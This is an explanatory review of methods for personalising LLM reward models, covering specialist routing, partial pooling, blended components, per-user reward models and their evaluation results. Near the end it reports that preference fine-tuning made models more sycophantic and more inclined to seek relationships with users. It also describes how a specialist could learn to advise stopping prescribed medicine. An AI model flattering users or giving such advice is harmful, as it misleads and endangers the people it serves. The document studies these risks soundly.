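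Identifying a user's type requires pairs that the types tend to answer differently. By Bayes' rule, an answer multiplies the odds between two types by the ratio of the probabilities that each type would give it. For the pairs above, that ratio is 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. If both types prefer a correct reply to a wrong one 95% of the time, the ratio is 1, and a hundred such answers leave the odds unchanged. A long voting history can therefore provide very little evidence about a user's type.

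A provider can write a contested pair instead of waiting for one to turn up. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that finds, after each answer, the aspect of the user's taste that is still most uncertain, then generates two replies that differ mainly in that aspect. In the paper's formula, the information an answer adds is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of that answer. A question whose answer is already 95% certain therefore adds less than a fifth as much as one where both answers are equally likely. The method needs 10 to 20 questions per user, and in a test with real people, they preferred its replies to GPT-4o's default replies 67% of the time.

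### Menus and recorded traits

The provider can also let users choose for themselves. In November 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT users choose from eight styles, including Professional, Friendly, Candid and Efficient. A provider doesn't need separately trained policies to offer such a menu, since it can give one policy different instructions for each style.

A menu needs no voting history, and a user who picks badly can switch. But users have to know what they want and recognise it from a label. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) points out that people often can't fully explain why they prefer one response to another. They can compare two replies without having to explain their choice.

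Recorded traits, such as language or age, require no effort from the user, but a trait related to taste helps with assignment only if it changes the best guess for some users. In the earlier example, 35 of 50 Spanish writers and 25 of 50 English writers wanted the short reply. Giving everyone the short reply is right for 60 users in 100. The best rule based on language gives Spanish writers the short reply and English writers either one, which is also right for 60. Language therefore improved the predicted probabilities in that example without making assignment more accurate.

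### Letting the prompt decide

Frick and colleagues' Prompt-to-Leaderboard chooses an LLM based on the prompt. They take a small language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a Bradley–Terry (BT) score for each of 130 LLMs. They then train the whole model on Arena votes so that the win probabilities implied by the scores match the results. The router sends each new prompt to the available LLM with the highest score. It sent many maths prompts to OpenAI's o1 and many creative ones to an experimental Gemini model.

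The router led the best single LLM by 25 points overall, and by 51 points when Frick and colleagues compared each system's weakest category. If the provider sets a limit on average cost, the router maximises the expected win rate within that limit, which can mean choosing randomly between a cheap LLM and an expensive one.

Frick and colleagues also rank models for individual users, who don't have to cast any votes. They predict the models' win rates on every prompt in a user's history, average them, and fit one set of Bradley-Terry (BT) scores to the result. In tests on Chinese and maths prompts, 100 to 250 prompts were enough to produce a ranking close to the one fitted to actual votes.

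Such a ranking is personal only in that it reflects what someone asks about. When the hundred users all type the same question about the medicine, a rule that uses only the prompt can be right at most 60% of the time.

### MiCRo

MiCRo is the method for which Shen and colleagues proved their lower limit on a single model's loss. It also uses a written description of what the user wants, and it trains in two stages.

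In the first stage, it learns several reward functions, or *heads*, from ordinary comparisons. All heads share a reward model with 3 billion parameters, which stays frozen, and each adds one layer of its own. A small network called the router reads the prompt x and gives each head k a weight f_k(x), with the weights summing to 1. Training minimises the average over all comparisons of

−log [ sum over k of f_k(x) · P_k(chosen beats rejected) ]

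where P_k is the BT probability according to head k. A penalty pulls the weights towards equality so that no head takes over.

The second stage leaves the heads alone and trains only the router. Its input is now the prompt plus a description such as "Provides clear and easy-to-follow instructions for implementing the design". Shen and colleagues use 50 labelled comparisons for each criterion, or 450 in total for one data set and 250 for the other. For each comparison, the Hedge algorithm computes a target for the router:

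new weight of head k ∝ old weight × P_k(chosen beats rejected)^(1/τ)

The router then learns to predict these targets from the text. The temperature τ determines how strongly the weights favour the head that gives the user's choice a higher probability. If two heads start with equal weights and give that choice probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, a τ of 1 would move the weights only to 53% and 47%. But Shen and colleagues set τ to 0.001 or lower. At 0.001, the ratio of the two weights becomes (0.8/0.7)^1000, or about 10^58, so the better head gets almost all the weight. In effect, MiCRo therefore assigns each labelled comparison to one head instead of blending several.

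#### Results against a single model

Shen and colleagues tested MiCRo on RPR, a data set in which the preferred response depends on the stated criterion, and on HelpSteer2, which has human ratings on five criteria. This is how often each method predicted the preferred response:

| Method | RPR | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 65.9% | 76.3% |
| Mixture with fixed weights | 78.4% | 76.0% |
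| MiCRo with its router | 82.2% | 78.3% |
| Best MiCRo head for each criterion, chosen in hindsight | 92.1% | 81.1% |

The last row shows the highest score possible when picking one head per criterion. The router closes 62% of the gap between the single model and that score on RPR, and 41% on HelpSteer2. The same heads reached 89.7% on RPR when Shen and colleagues set the weights for each criterion using 16 labelled test examples, so most of the remaining loss there comes from the weights.

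A wrong match does much more harm on some criteria than on others. On clarity, the best head is right 100% of the time, the worst 9% and the single model 47%, so a rule that chose between those two heads would have to pick the better one 42% of the time to match the single model. On humour, the best head is right 96% of the time, the worst 29% and the single model 88%, so the rule would have to pick the better head 88% of the time. MiCRo's router did worse than the single model on three of the nine RPR criteria, including storytelling (75% against 84%), and on two of the five in HelpSteer2.

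Much of the 16-point lead on RPR also comes from a weak baseline. The single model in the table learned from only about 5,800 comparisons. When Shen and colleagues trained both methods on a much larger general data set and tested them on RPR again, the single model scored 80.0% and MiCRo 81.1%.

Each "user" in these tests is a criterion, and the router is given a description of the one that applies. Its task is therefore closer to selecting from a list than to inferring a person's preferences. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that real users often don't state what they want.

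#### An outside test

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, found that MiCRo's first stage gives all heads nearly equal weights on every prompt, and that the heads behave much alike. They kept the architecture but changed the penalties to encourage the router to concentrate on a few heads for each prompt while using all heads equally often overall, and to make the heads' outputs differ. MiCRo's penalty also prevents one head from dominating, but it does this by discouraging the router from concentrating on a few heads for any single prompt.

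Both versions then adapted to seven RPR criteria, using 50 examples. MiCRo's accuracy rose 9 points to 53.3%, and the sparser version's rose 26 points to 72.1%. A single model scored 45.2% here. MiCRo's own tests probably gave higher figures because they put the criterion in the prompt. On simulated individual users, adaptation raised the sparser version's accuracy by 2.5 points and lowered MiCRo's by 0.9. However, the sparser version lost one to three points of accuracy on general comparisons.

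### Assigning users by their past choices

If a provider can link a user's choices together, it can assign the user to the specialist that fits them best. *CARD* (2026) describes a simple version in which an encoder turns each user's history into a list of numbers, and the user gets only the adapter trained for the cluster with the nearest centre. *P-GenRM* (2026) proposes clustering the preferences it infers from users' histories and using the cluster centres as prototypes to fill in missing preferences for new users who have given little feedback.

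*Soft* assignment instead mixes the specialists in proportion to how well each one fits. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compares hard and soft assignment in federated learning, where users' data stay on their own devices. The first test simulated 40 users in four equal groups, which differed in whether they liked simple or advanced text and whether they liked humour. Specialists trained on the true groups predicted 92.1% of choices. When the method had to find the groups itself, hard assignment reached 68.8% and soft assignment 51.7%. Each user was matched on the basis of 50 choices, so having too few answers was probably not the main problem. Poor early matches also make each specialist learn from the wrong users.

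The second test used 34 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. Hard assignment predicted 59.1% of choices and soft assignment 60.9%, while a single model trained in the same federated way predicted 60.8%. After further training on each person's own choices, hard and soft assignment both predicted 57%, while a model first trained on everyone's pooled data predicted 61.0%. The best result, 64.4%, came from a single starting model whose training sampled the inferred groups equally. Each method was run only once, with 50 test choices per person, so differences of a point or two mean little, but neither form of assignment shows an advantage.

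### Blending shared components

Some users fall between types. In a blended reward model, such as the one Park and colleagues used before clustering, each user's reward is a weighted sum of shared components, and only the weights differ between users.

Suppose one component scores the short reply about the medicine 2 points above the long one, and another scores it 1 point below. For a user who weights the components equally, the weighted average gap is 0.5, which gives a 62% chance of picking the short reply. For a user with weights of 0.25 and 0.75, the chance is 44%. Hard assignment would predict either 88% or 27% for each user.

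To serve a new user, the provider has to estimate only a few weights. Because the components stay fixed, fitting the weights is an ordinary logistic regression, which has no poor local optima.

#### Where the components come from

Barreto and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, learn the components together with the weight that each person who supplied training comparisons gives to them. They tested this on 500 simulated users, each of whom liked or disliked 13 measurable features of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. With ten examples from a new user, the method predicted about 70% of choices. The general-purpose LLMs Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than chance with the same ten examples in their prompts.

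Fitting new weights on top of a standard reward model's features also did no better than the aggregate in that test. Barreto and colleagues conclude that the features can capture how people differ only if training keeps track of who made each choice. They also prove a bound on the gap between training loss and loss on new users, and this bound is smallest when every comparison comes from a different person. That favours recruiting many people, but a provider can't work out anyone's weights from a single comparison.

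Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, need no identifiers. For each comparison, they subtract the rejected response's internal representation from the chosen one's. Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which these differences vary most, and each direction becomes a component. With L_k as component k's average loss on the new user's examples, its weight is

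w_k = exp(−L_k) / [sum over all components j of exp(−L_j)]

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) fits components and weights jointly, as Barreto and colleagues do, but requires each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to 1.

#### Accuracy for new users

| Method | Data | Examples per new user | Aggregate | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, Gemma 2B | RPR | 5 | 71.4% | 90.0% |
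| Luo and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | RPR | 5 | 84.4% | 93.1% |
| LoRe | PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| LoRe | Reddit TL;DR | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| LoRe | PRISM | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

Only the last two rows involve real people. In the RPR rows, each "user" is again a criterion, and PersonalLLM's users are mixtures of reward models.

Luo and colleagues' results allow a comparison between blending and hard assignment. For each criterion, they report the best of 100 components, chosen in hindsight. Across the five criteria, these components average 87% for Gemma and 94% for Llama, while blends based on five examples average 90% and 93%. The blends therefore did about as well as a perfect choice of one component. With only three examples, the results were unstable.

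The choice of components may matter less than it seems. When Luo and colleagues replaced the principal components with 100 random directions, Gemma still reached 84.8%, keeping nearly three quarters of the improvement over the aggregate. With Llama, one kind of random direction gave 87.5%, but another gave 82.3%, which is slightly below the aggregate.

The result on PRISM, a dataset of conversations between LLMs and people from 75 countries, is the most encouraging and the hardest to explain. LoRe gained 10 points for 643 new users from about four examples each. In the two-type calculation above, five answers gained 12 points, but only because every pair was contested and the types were very different. On Reddit, 50 examples gained only 2.4 points. Part of the PRISM gain might come from LoRe's components being better for everyone. Giving all new users the same average weights would show how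 much of the gain depends on matching.

#### From blended rewards to answers

Barreto and colleagues tested their blended reward model by having it pick the best of up to 40 responses per prompt. It chose the user's preferred response more often than the aggregate model did, and its lead grew with the number of responses.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, go further and blend the policies, one for each reward. They infer a probability distribution over the user's reward weights from pairwise choices, then merge the policies' parameters using the mean of that distribution, so no user needs a training run.

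The distribution also shows how much the provider still doesn't know about the user. In simulations that matched the method's assumptions, its 90% intervals contained the true weight 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. Intervals this reliable can still be wide, and a provider could use the width to decide whether to ask another question or stay with the aggregate.

### Several answers or a random one

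A provider can avoid choosing a specialist by showing an answer from each. If the hundred users see both the short and the long reply, everyone finds the one they want, and the portfolio reaches its full coverage. But the provider has to generate every answer, and the user has to read them all. Showing every answer also works only for differences the user can see. Someone asking about a medicine may not notice that one reply leaves out a dangerous exception.

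When a user chooses between the two replies, they also answer a contested pair, which helps identify their type. The provider could therefore show both replies at first and switch to one when it is sure enough of the user's type.

Picking a specialist at random needs no information about the user, but it spreads errors across users without reducing them. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a question on which 51% of people prefer one response and 49% the other. Always giving the majority's response leaves 49% of people unhappy every time, while sampling in proportion to the split leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. For the medicine question, sampling gives the forty users their preferred reply 40% of the time instead of never, but the sixty get theirs 60% of the time instead of always, so the average match falls from 60% to 52%.

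How often the provider draws also matters. If it draws again for every request, each user gets a mixture of good and bad matches. If it draws once per user and keeps the result, 52% of users always get the right specialist and 48% always get the wrong one. With the specialists from the break-even example, both versions correctly predict 56% of choices on average, which is below the aggregate's 60%. But under the second version, nearly half of the users would keep a specialist that predicts only 30% of their choices.

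## When a specialist does worse than the aggregate

A specialist can predict worse than the aggregate model even if the provider matches every user to the right group. It learns from only its own group's votes, so its estimates contain more random error. Whether it predicts better than the aggregate depends on how many votes the group has cast and how far the group's taste is from the average.

### How many votes a specialist needs

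Suppose a provider wants to predict how often one group of users will prefer the short reply. It can use the group's own win rate, from n votes. If the true rate is near 50%, the average squared error of that estimate is about 0.25/n. Or it can use the win rate among all users. With enough votes, that figure has almost no random error, but it misses the group's true rate by Δ, the distance between the group and the average, so its squared error is Δ². The group's own votes therefore give the better estimate when

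n > 0.25/Δ²

For a group that differs from the average by 10 percentage points, a specialist needs more than 25 votes to do better than the aggregate. It needs more than 100 votes if the group differs by 5 points, and more than 625 if the group differs by 2 points.

The provider doesn't know Δ in advance, and the votes give little information about it near the break-even point. At 100 votes, a 5-point gap is one standard error, so chance alone often produces a gap that large. A true 5-point gap reaches two standard errors only at about 400 votes.

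A ranking needs many more votes than a single win rate. A Bradley–Terry (BT) ranking of 52 LLMs has 51 free scores, and each adds about 1/(2n) to the expected log loss on new votes. Using the aggregate ranking instead adds about 2Δ² per vote, where Δ is now the typical difference in win rates across pairs of LLMs. The specialised ranking therefore needs about 51 times as many votes to match the aggregate, or 1,275 for a typical difference of 10 points and 5,100 for 5 points. This agrees with Frick and colleagues' estimate, and the smallest Arena language groups have far fewer votes.

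The same count doesn't work for a neural reward model, which has billions of weights but has already been trained on a lot of text. The provider has to compare the specialist with the aggregate on held-out votes instead.

### Partial pooling

A provider doesn't have to choose between the two estimates. *Partial pooling* shrinks each group's estimate towards the average:

estimate = w × (group's own win rate) + (1 − w) × (average win rate), where w = n / (n + 0.25/τ²)

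Here τ is the standard deviation of the groups' true win rates around the average. If τ is 5 percentage points, a group with 100 votes has a w of 0.5. If that group chose the short reply 70% of the time and the average is 60%, its estimate is 65%. With 25 votes, the estimate would be 62%.

The provider can estimate τ from how much the groups' observed win rates vary. With 50 votes per group, chance alone gives these win rates a standard deviation of 7.1 points. If the observed standard deviation is 8.7 points, the estimate of τ is √(8.7² − 7.1²), or about 5 points.

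This table shows the typical error of each method, in percentage points, when τ is 5:

| Votes in the group | Group's own votes | Average of all users | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 2.2 |

Partial pooling, the standard remedy, does best on average across groups in every row, but it can make estimates worse for the groups that most need a specialist. For example, suppose a very unusual group prefers the short reply 80% of the time and has cast 50 votes. The win rate calculated from those votes alone would typically be off by 6 points. Partial pooling gives the votes a weight of one third and estimates about 67%, which is 13 points too low.

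#### An example with 28 LLMs

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) applied partial pooling to comparisons by 23,404 people in the US and UK. Its Bradley-Terry model, extended to allow ties, gives each LLM a global score plus separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics. The ranking for a young Asian Democrat comes from adding the three relevant adjustments to each LLM's global score, so it doesn't depend on having many people with exactly that combination.

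Each of 22 demographic groups had between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. By the calculation above, a separate ranking of 28 LLMs based on 2,000 comparisons would beat the aggregate only if the group's win rates typically differed from the aggregate's by about 6 points or more. If groups share votes, a group's ranking can beat the aggregate with smaller differences.

An LLM's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for politics and 1.3 for ethnicity. Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. Some of these shifts may be trivial, because many of the lower-ranked LLMs have nearly equal scores, so a small adjustment can move them several places.

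#### Sharing votes between reward models

Reward models can also share votes across users. One method trains a single model on every vote twice, once with the voter's identity attached and once with a generic user in its place. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with seven others on three data sets. The method was the most accurate on all three, up to 6% ahead of separate reward models for each user.

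One of the eight simulated users in PersonalLLM agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. A separate reward model captured that user's preferences, but the shared model captured them only partly.

Specialisation made little difference where people mostly agreed. Each of the five people in the Reddit summary data agreed with the majority on 81% to 87% of comparisons, and almost every method Dong and colleagues tried on that data, including the aggregate, did about equally well.

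In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026) tested the sharing method on real people. They invited back 530 participants from the PRISM study, in 52 countries, two years after they had first rated LLM responses. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which. One had been trained on everyone's PRISM ratings, and another also used a learned representation of that participant. Participants preferred both to an ordinary LLM, but the personalised model had only a marginal advantage over the pooled one, so most of the benefit came from training on a diverse group's ratings. This result may not hold for specialisation in general, because PRISM had collected only about 46 ratings per person and people's tastes may have changed in two years.

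### Reward models for single users

A reward model for each user is the most extreme form of specialisation. Zhang and He (2026) tried it on five writing tasks in *Test-Time Personalization*. An LLM that had seen examples of a user's writing produced up to 30 drafts, and a reward model picked one. Zhang and He scored the chosen draft by how many words and phrases it shared with what the user had actually written.

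On LongLaMP product reviews, per-user reward models picked worse drafts than a global model trained on all users' data. On LaMP-5, which involves writing titles for scholarly papers, the global model did no better than picking at random.

Zhang and He attribute these results to two kinds of failure. In *user-level collapse*, a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything a user might receive. They count a user as collapsed if predicted and true scores have a correlation below 0.1. In the product-review task, 25% of users collapsed with per-user models and none did with the global model, even though the per-user models had a higher average correlation (0.43 against 0.40). In *query-level reward hacking*, the correlation for a request is negative, so the model tends to pick the worse drafts. On LaMP-5, this happened for 46% of requests with the global model and 37% with per-user models.

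They combine the two in a formula for the quality of the chosen draft:

average quality + (1 − α) · [(1 − β) · ρ₊ − β · ρ₋] · σ · c · √(ln N)

Here α is the share of collapsed users, β is the share of requests with a negative correlation, and ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the average sizes of the positive and negative correlations. N is the number of drafts, σ measures how much they vary in quality, and c is a constant. More drafts help only if the middle part of the formula is positive. Across the five tasks, that part averaged 0.20 for the global model and 0.19 for the per-user ones, so personalisation gained nothing overall.

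#### A remedy that uses the same data

Collapse mostly affects users whose drafts all have similar true scores. Ordinary training minimises squared error, and for these users a constant prediction is already nearly optimal. Zhang and He have the reward model predict a variance as well as a score, and train it to minimise

½ · log(variance) + (true score − predicted score)² / (2 · variance)

If the variance is four times as large, an error then has only a quarter of the effect on the predicted score during training. The model can greatly reduce the influence of examples it fits poorly by raising their variance, but this makes the first term larger. A second part of the loss trains it to rank the best drafts correctly.

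With this change, no users collapsed, the share of requests with a negative correlation fell from 25% to 6%, and the middle part of the formula rose to 0.61. On news headlines, the average score was 0.139 with squared error, 0.156 with the predicted variance and 0.179 with both changes, compared with about 0.128 for random picks. The training data were the same each time, so a shortage of data can't fully explain why the ordinary per-user models did badly.

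The evidence for the original failure is weaker than it looks. The product-review task had only 20 users, so 25% of them is five people. Zhang and He also repeated the tests with two other ways of writing the drafts, and the ordinary per-user models beat the global one on all five tasks both times. On product reviews, the per-user models scored 0.175 against the global model's 0.164 in one repeat, and 0.278 against 0.263 in the other.

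The paper's test of how much data a user needs is hard to interpret. On headlines, training on half of each user's history gave a score of 0.141, and using all of it gave 0.179. The gain over random picks roughly quadrupled, while the reward model's correlation with the true scores rose only from 0.887 to 0.916. The paper's formula makes the gain proportional to a correlation, so something else probably differed between the two runs. All the users also had unusually long histories, and most people would supply much less data.

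### Two clusters of annotators

In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) took 21 of the people who had judged Reddit summaries, divided them into two clusters, and trained a reward model for each cluster. The cluster models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of held-out choices, compared with 52.1% for a single model for all 21 people. They conclude that the specialised models fit their groups better.

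These gaps are too small to support that. The paper gives no error bars and no test-set size for the 21 annotators. A gap of 1.1 points would equal two standard errors if each of the two models were tested on about 17,000 independent comparisons, and a gap of 0.6 points would require about 60,000. The full data set, with 40 annotators, has 150,000 comparisons. Even if 30% of all of these were held out for testing, each cluster would have only about 22,500.

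The pooled model's score also covers all 21 people, so it isn't clear how well that model did on each cluster, and one cluster may be easier to predict. Moreover, 52% is barely better than a coin toss, whereas aggregate models in the studies of Reddit summaries described earlier reached 61% to 64%. Shashidhar and colleagues used GPT-Neo, a small, old language model that seems to have learned very little from the votes. The experiment is therefore weak evidence either for or against clusters.

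### What general reward models miss

Other tests show why a provider might still want specialists. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of answers to questions from different users. In each pair, one answer covers the points the user cared about and the other deliberately avoids them. Human raters scored the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's needs and the second about 1.5, but rated both highly for accuracy and relevance. The best general model, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right answer at most 76% of the time in any of the three subject areas. Most scores were between 60% and 75%, with a margin of error of about 3 points.

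The models fell short mainly because they lacked information. In the main test, they saw the question and the two answers but nothing about the user, so they had to guess what the user needed. They did better than 50% partly because the answers that met the user's needs were also slightly better in general. When the prompt included the user's actual requirements, accuracy was nearly perfect.

Finding those requirements is the hard part. Ma and colleagues found that adding a user's past questions to the prompt made the reward models less accurate. Accuracy recovered, and often rose above the original level, when a separate model first turned those questions into a list of likely requirements. Five reward models designed for personalisation scored 49% to 68%, below the best general ones, but the researchers had trained them on other data and apparently withheld users' past questions in this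 comparison.

*PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu et al., 2025) found a similar pattern in 8,298 test cases. Giving models an explicit description of a fictional user helped considerably, but letting them look up that user's past activity was no better than telling them nothing about the user. The best reward model was right on 82% of general questions and 76% of those written for a specific user. ArmoRM, whose weights depend only on the prompt, scored 73% and 58%.

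### Disagreement within groups

Members of the same recorded group often disagree, as the Spanish and English writers did about the short reply, and large studies of how people judge text suggest that this is typical. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained Llama 3 8B on 147,297 judgments by 2,614 people of qualities such as a text's offensiveness or politeness. Adding each person's age, gender, race and education improved predictions for people in the training data, but adding a unique identifier improved them much more. The traits gave almost no benefit for new people. Where the traits did help, the improvement came mainly from people with an unusual combination of them, which the model could use as an identifier. A specialist for a demographic group could appear accurate for the same reason if the provider tests it on the people whose judgments it was trained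 on.

Politics is a partial exception. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) found that demographic traits added little to predictions of individual ratings, except on a survey of political opinions, where party affiliation helped a lot. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), the strongest link between a trait and a label was between political ideology and calling an election post speculative. Ideology accounted for about 7% of the variance in that label (Cramér's V = 0.27).

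Some researchers build specialised models based on demographic groups. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) justifies this on the grounds that people from similar backgrounds may share regular patterns of judgment. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) provides some support, linking polarised judgments to annotators' ethnicity in all but one of the data sets it examines. But the influence of group identity seems to depend on the task. According to the survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026), it affects judgments on socially charged subjects such as toxicity, but doesn't consistently explain differences on less charged ones. A preference for short replies is probably closer to the less charged kind.

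#### Describing a group to a model

A provider could skip the training and tell an LLM to judge as a member of a group would. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested this with 23 open-weight LLMs, which rated texts for politeness, intimacy and offensiveness on a five-point scale. They compared the probabilities each LLM gave the five ratings with the ratings real members of the group chose.

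Without a demographic description, the LLMs' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated raters. Adding a description moved them closer to the ratings of majority groups but further from those of minority groups, especially on offensiveness. Describing two traits at once made this worse. For LLMs trained to follow instructions, the average effect across groups was small, so a provider who checked only the average would have missed the harm. The asymmetry appeared only in the LLMs with this training, and Occhipinti and colleagues see the training as a possible cause.

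In a study by Sorensen and colleagues, grouping people by their past ratings gave better predictions than the best demographic grouping of similar size. They had an LLM write short descriptions of people's values based on those ratings, then chose a few descriptions that together fitted everyone best. They used some of each new person's ratings to assign that person to a description, then predicted the rest.

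### Harms that accuracy doesn't measure

Most users agree that some replies are dangerous, and on those replies Δ is close to zero. A specialist is then no better than the aggregate, however many votes it learns from. Suppose the data contain 500 comparisons of one kind of dangerous reply. The aggregate learns from all 500, with a typical random error of at most 2.2 points. If the comparisons are split evenly among five specialists, each learns from only 100, and the typical error rises to as much as 5 points.

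Some evidence suggests that specialised reward models lose safety. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that did well on tests of safety and reasoning and trained it further on individual users' preferences. Its accuracy on those tests fell by up to 20% after training on the two synthetic data sets, where users disagreed a lot, but not after training on the Reddit data, where they mostly agreed. However, they compared the specialised models with the original model, not with one trained on the same users' pooled votes, so one can't tell how much of the loss came from specialisation and how much from the synthetic data.

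A specialist can also be harmful because it predicts its users *well*. If a small group likes being told to stop taking a prescribed medicine, their votes hardly affect the aggregate, but a specialist for them will learn to give that advice, and every measure of coverage and accuracy would improve as a result.

Specialists may also reinforce what their users already think. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) favours personalisation but lists filter bubbles, value lock-in and psychological manipulation among its risks. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns that a reward model trained only on one user's past feedback may exaggerate that user's extremes.

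Training amplifies a majority preference, as it did for the medicine question, and the majority within a cluster can be larger than the majority across all users. Suppose users prefer a reply that agrees with them over one that challenges them 60% of the time overall, but 80% of the time in one cluster. With the same reference model as before and a drift penalty of 0.5, a policy trained on everyone's votes gives the agreeable reply 69% of the time, while one trained only on the cluster's votes gives it 94% of the time.

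Keeping a single model doesn't avoid this problem. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on people's preferences made models, including the one trained on pooled ratings, more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. People rewarded these traits in short conversations, whatever their longer-term effects.

The provider has to test every specialist. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 prompts, it needs about 3,000 test prompts per specialist, or 15,000 for five. If each specialist still has an independent 5% chance of passing its tests with a serious fault, the probability that at least one does so is 23% for five specialists and 64% for twenty. A provider that blends specialists differently for each user can't test every blend.

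### Shared limits and small portfolios

Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", in which models adapt to each user only within safety constraints that apply to everyone. *One Adapts to Any* suggests building the constraints into training, or adding a shared safety model that filters the personalised model's output.

The aggregate model could supply these limits. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) proves that a single reward model can learn a safety preference that all users share, even if they otherwise want different things. In one test, most users wanted the same target and supplied ten times as much data as the others. The model scored safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour, but it also gave extra reward for pursuing the majority's target. If such a model were used to limit specialists, it could suppress harmless minority tastes along with dangerous ones. The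 rule for removing outlier reward models had the same drawback.

If the provider applies the limit by adding the shared model's reward to the specialist's, it has to choose a weight for the shared reward. Suppose a specialist scores a dangerous reply 3 points above a safe one, and the shared model scores it 2 points below. The safe reply scores higher overall only if the shared reward's weight is more than 1.5, and another specialist may need a different weight. A filter that rejects every reply below a fixed safety score needs no weight, but it still depends on the shared model giving dangerous replies low scores.

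Keeping the portfolio small also helps, because each specialist has more votes to learn from and the provider has fewer models to test. Sorensen and colleagues measured the loss in predictive power from using only a few groups. On conversations rated for toxicity and on political opinions, assigning people to just two groups kept 60% and 51%, respectively, of the improvement that came from seeing their past ratings. Eight groups did roughly as well as a separate description for each person. For hate speech and moral judgments, eight groups kept much less of the improvement, though at least 20%. They had too little data on chat preferences to draw a firm conclusion. In all of these tests, one shared model made the predictions from a written description of the group, so each group benefited from everybody's ratings. Separate models for the same groups would need more votes to do as well.
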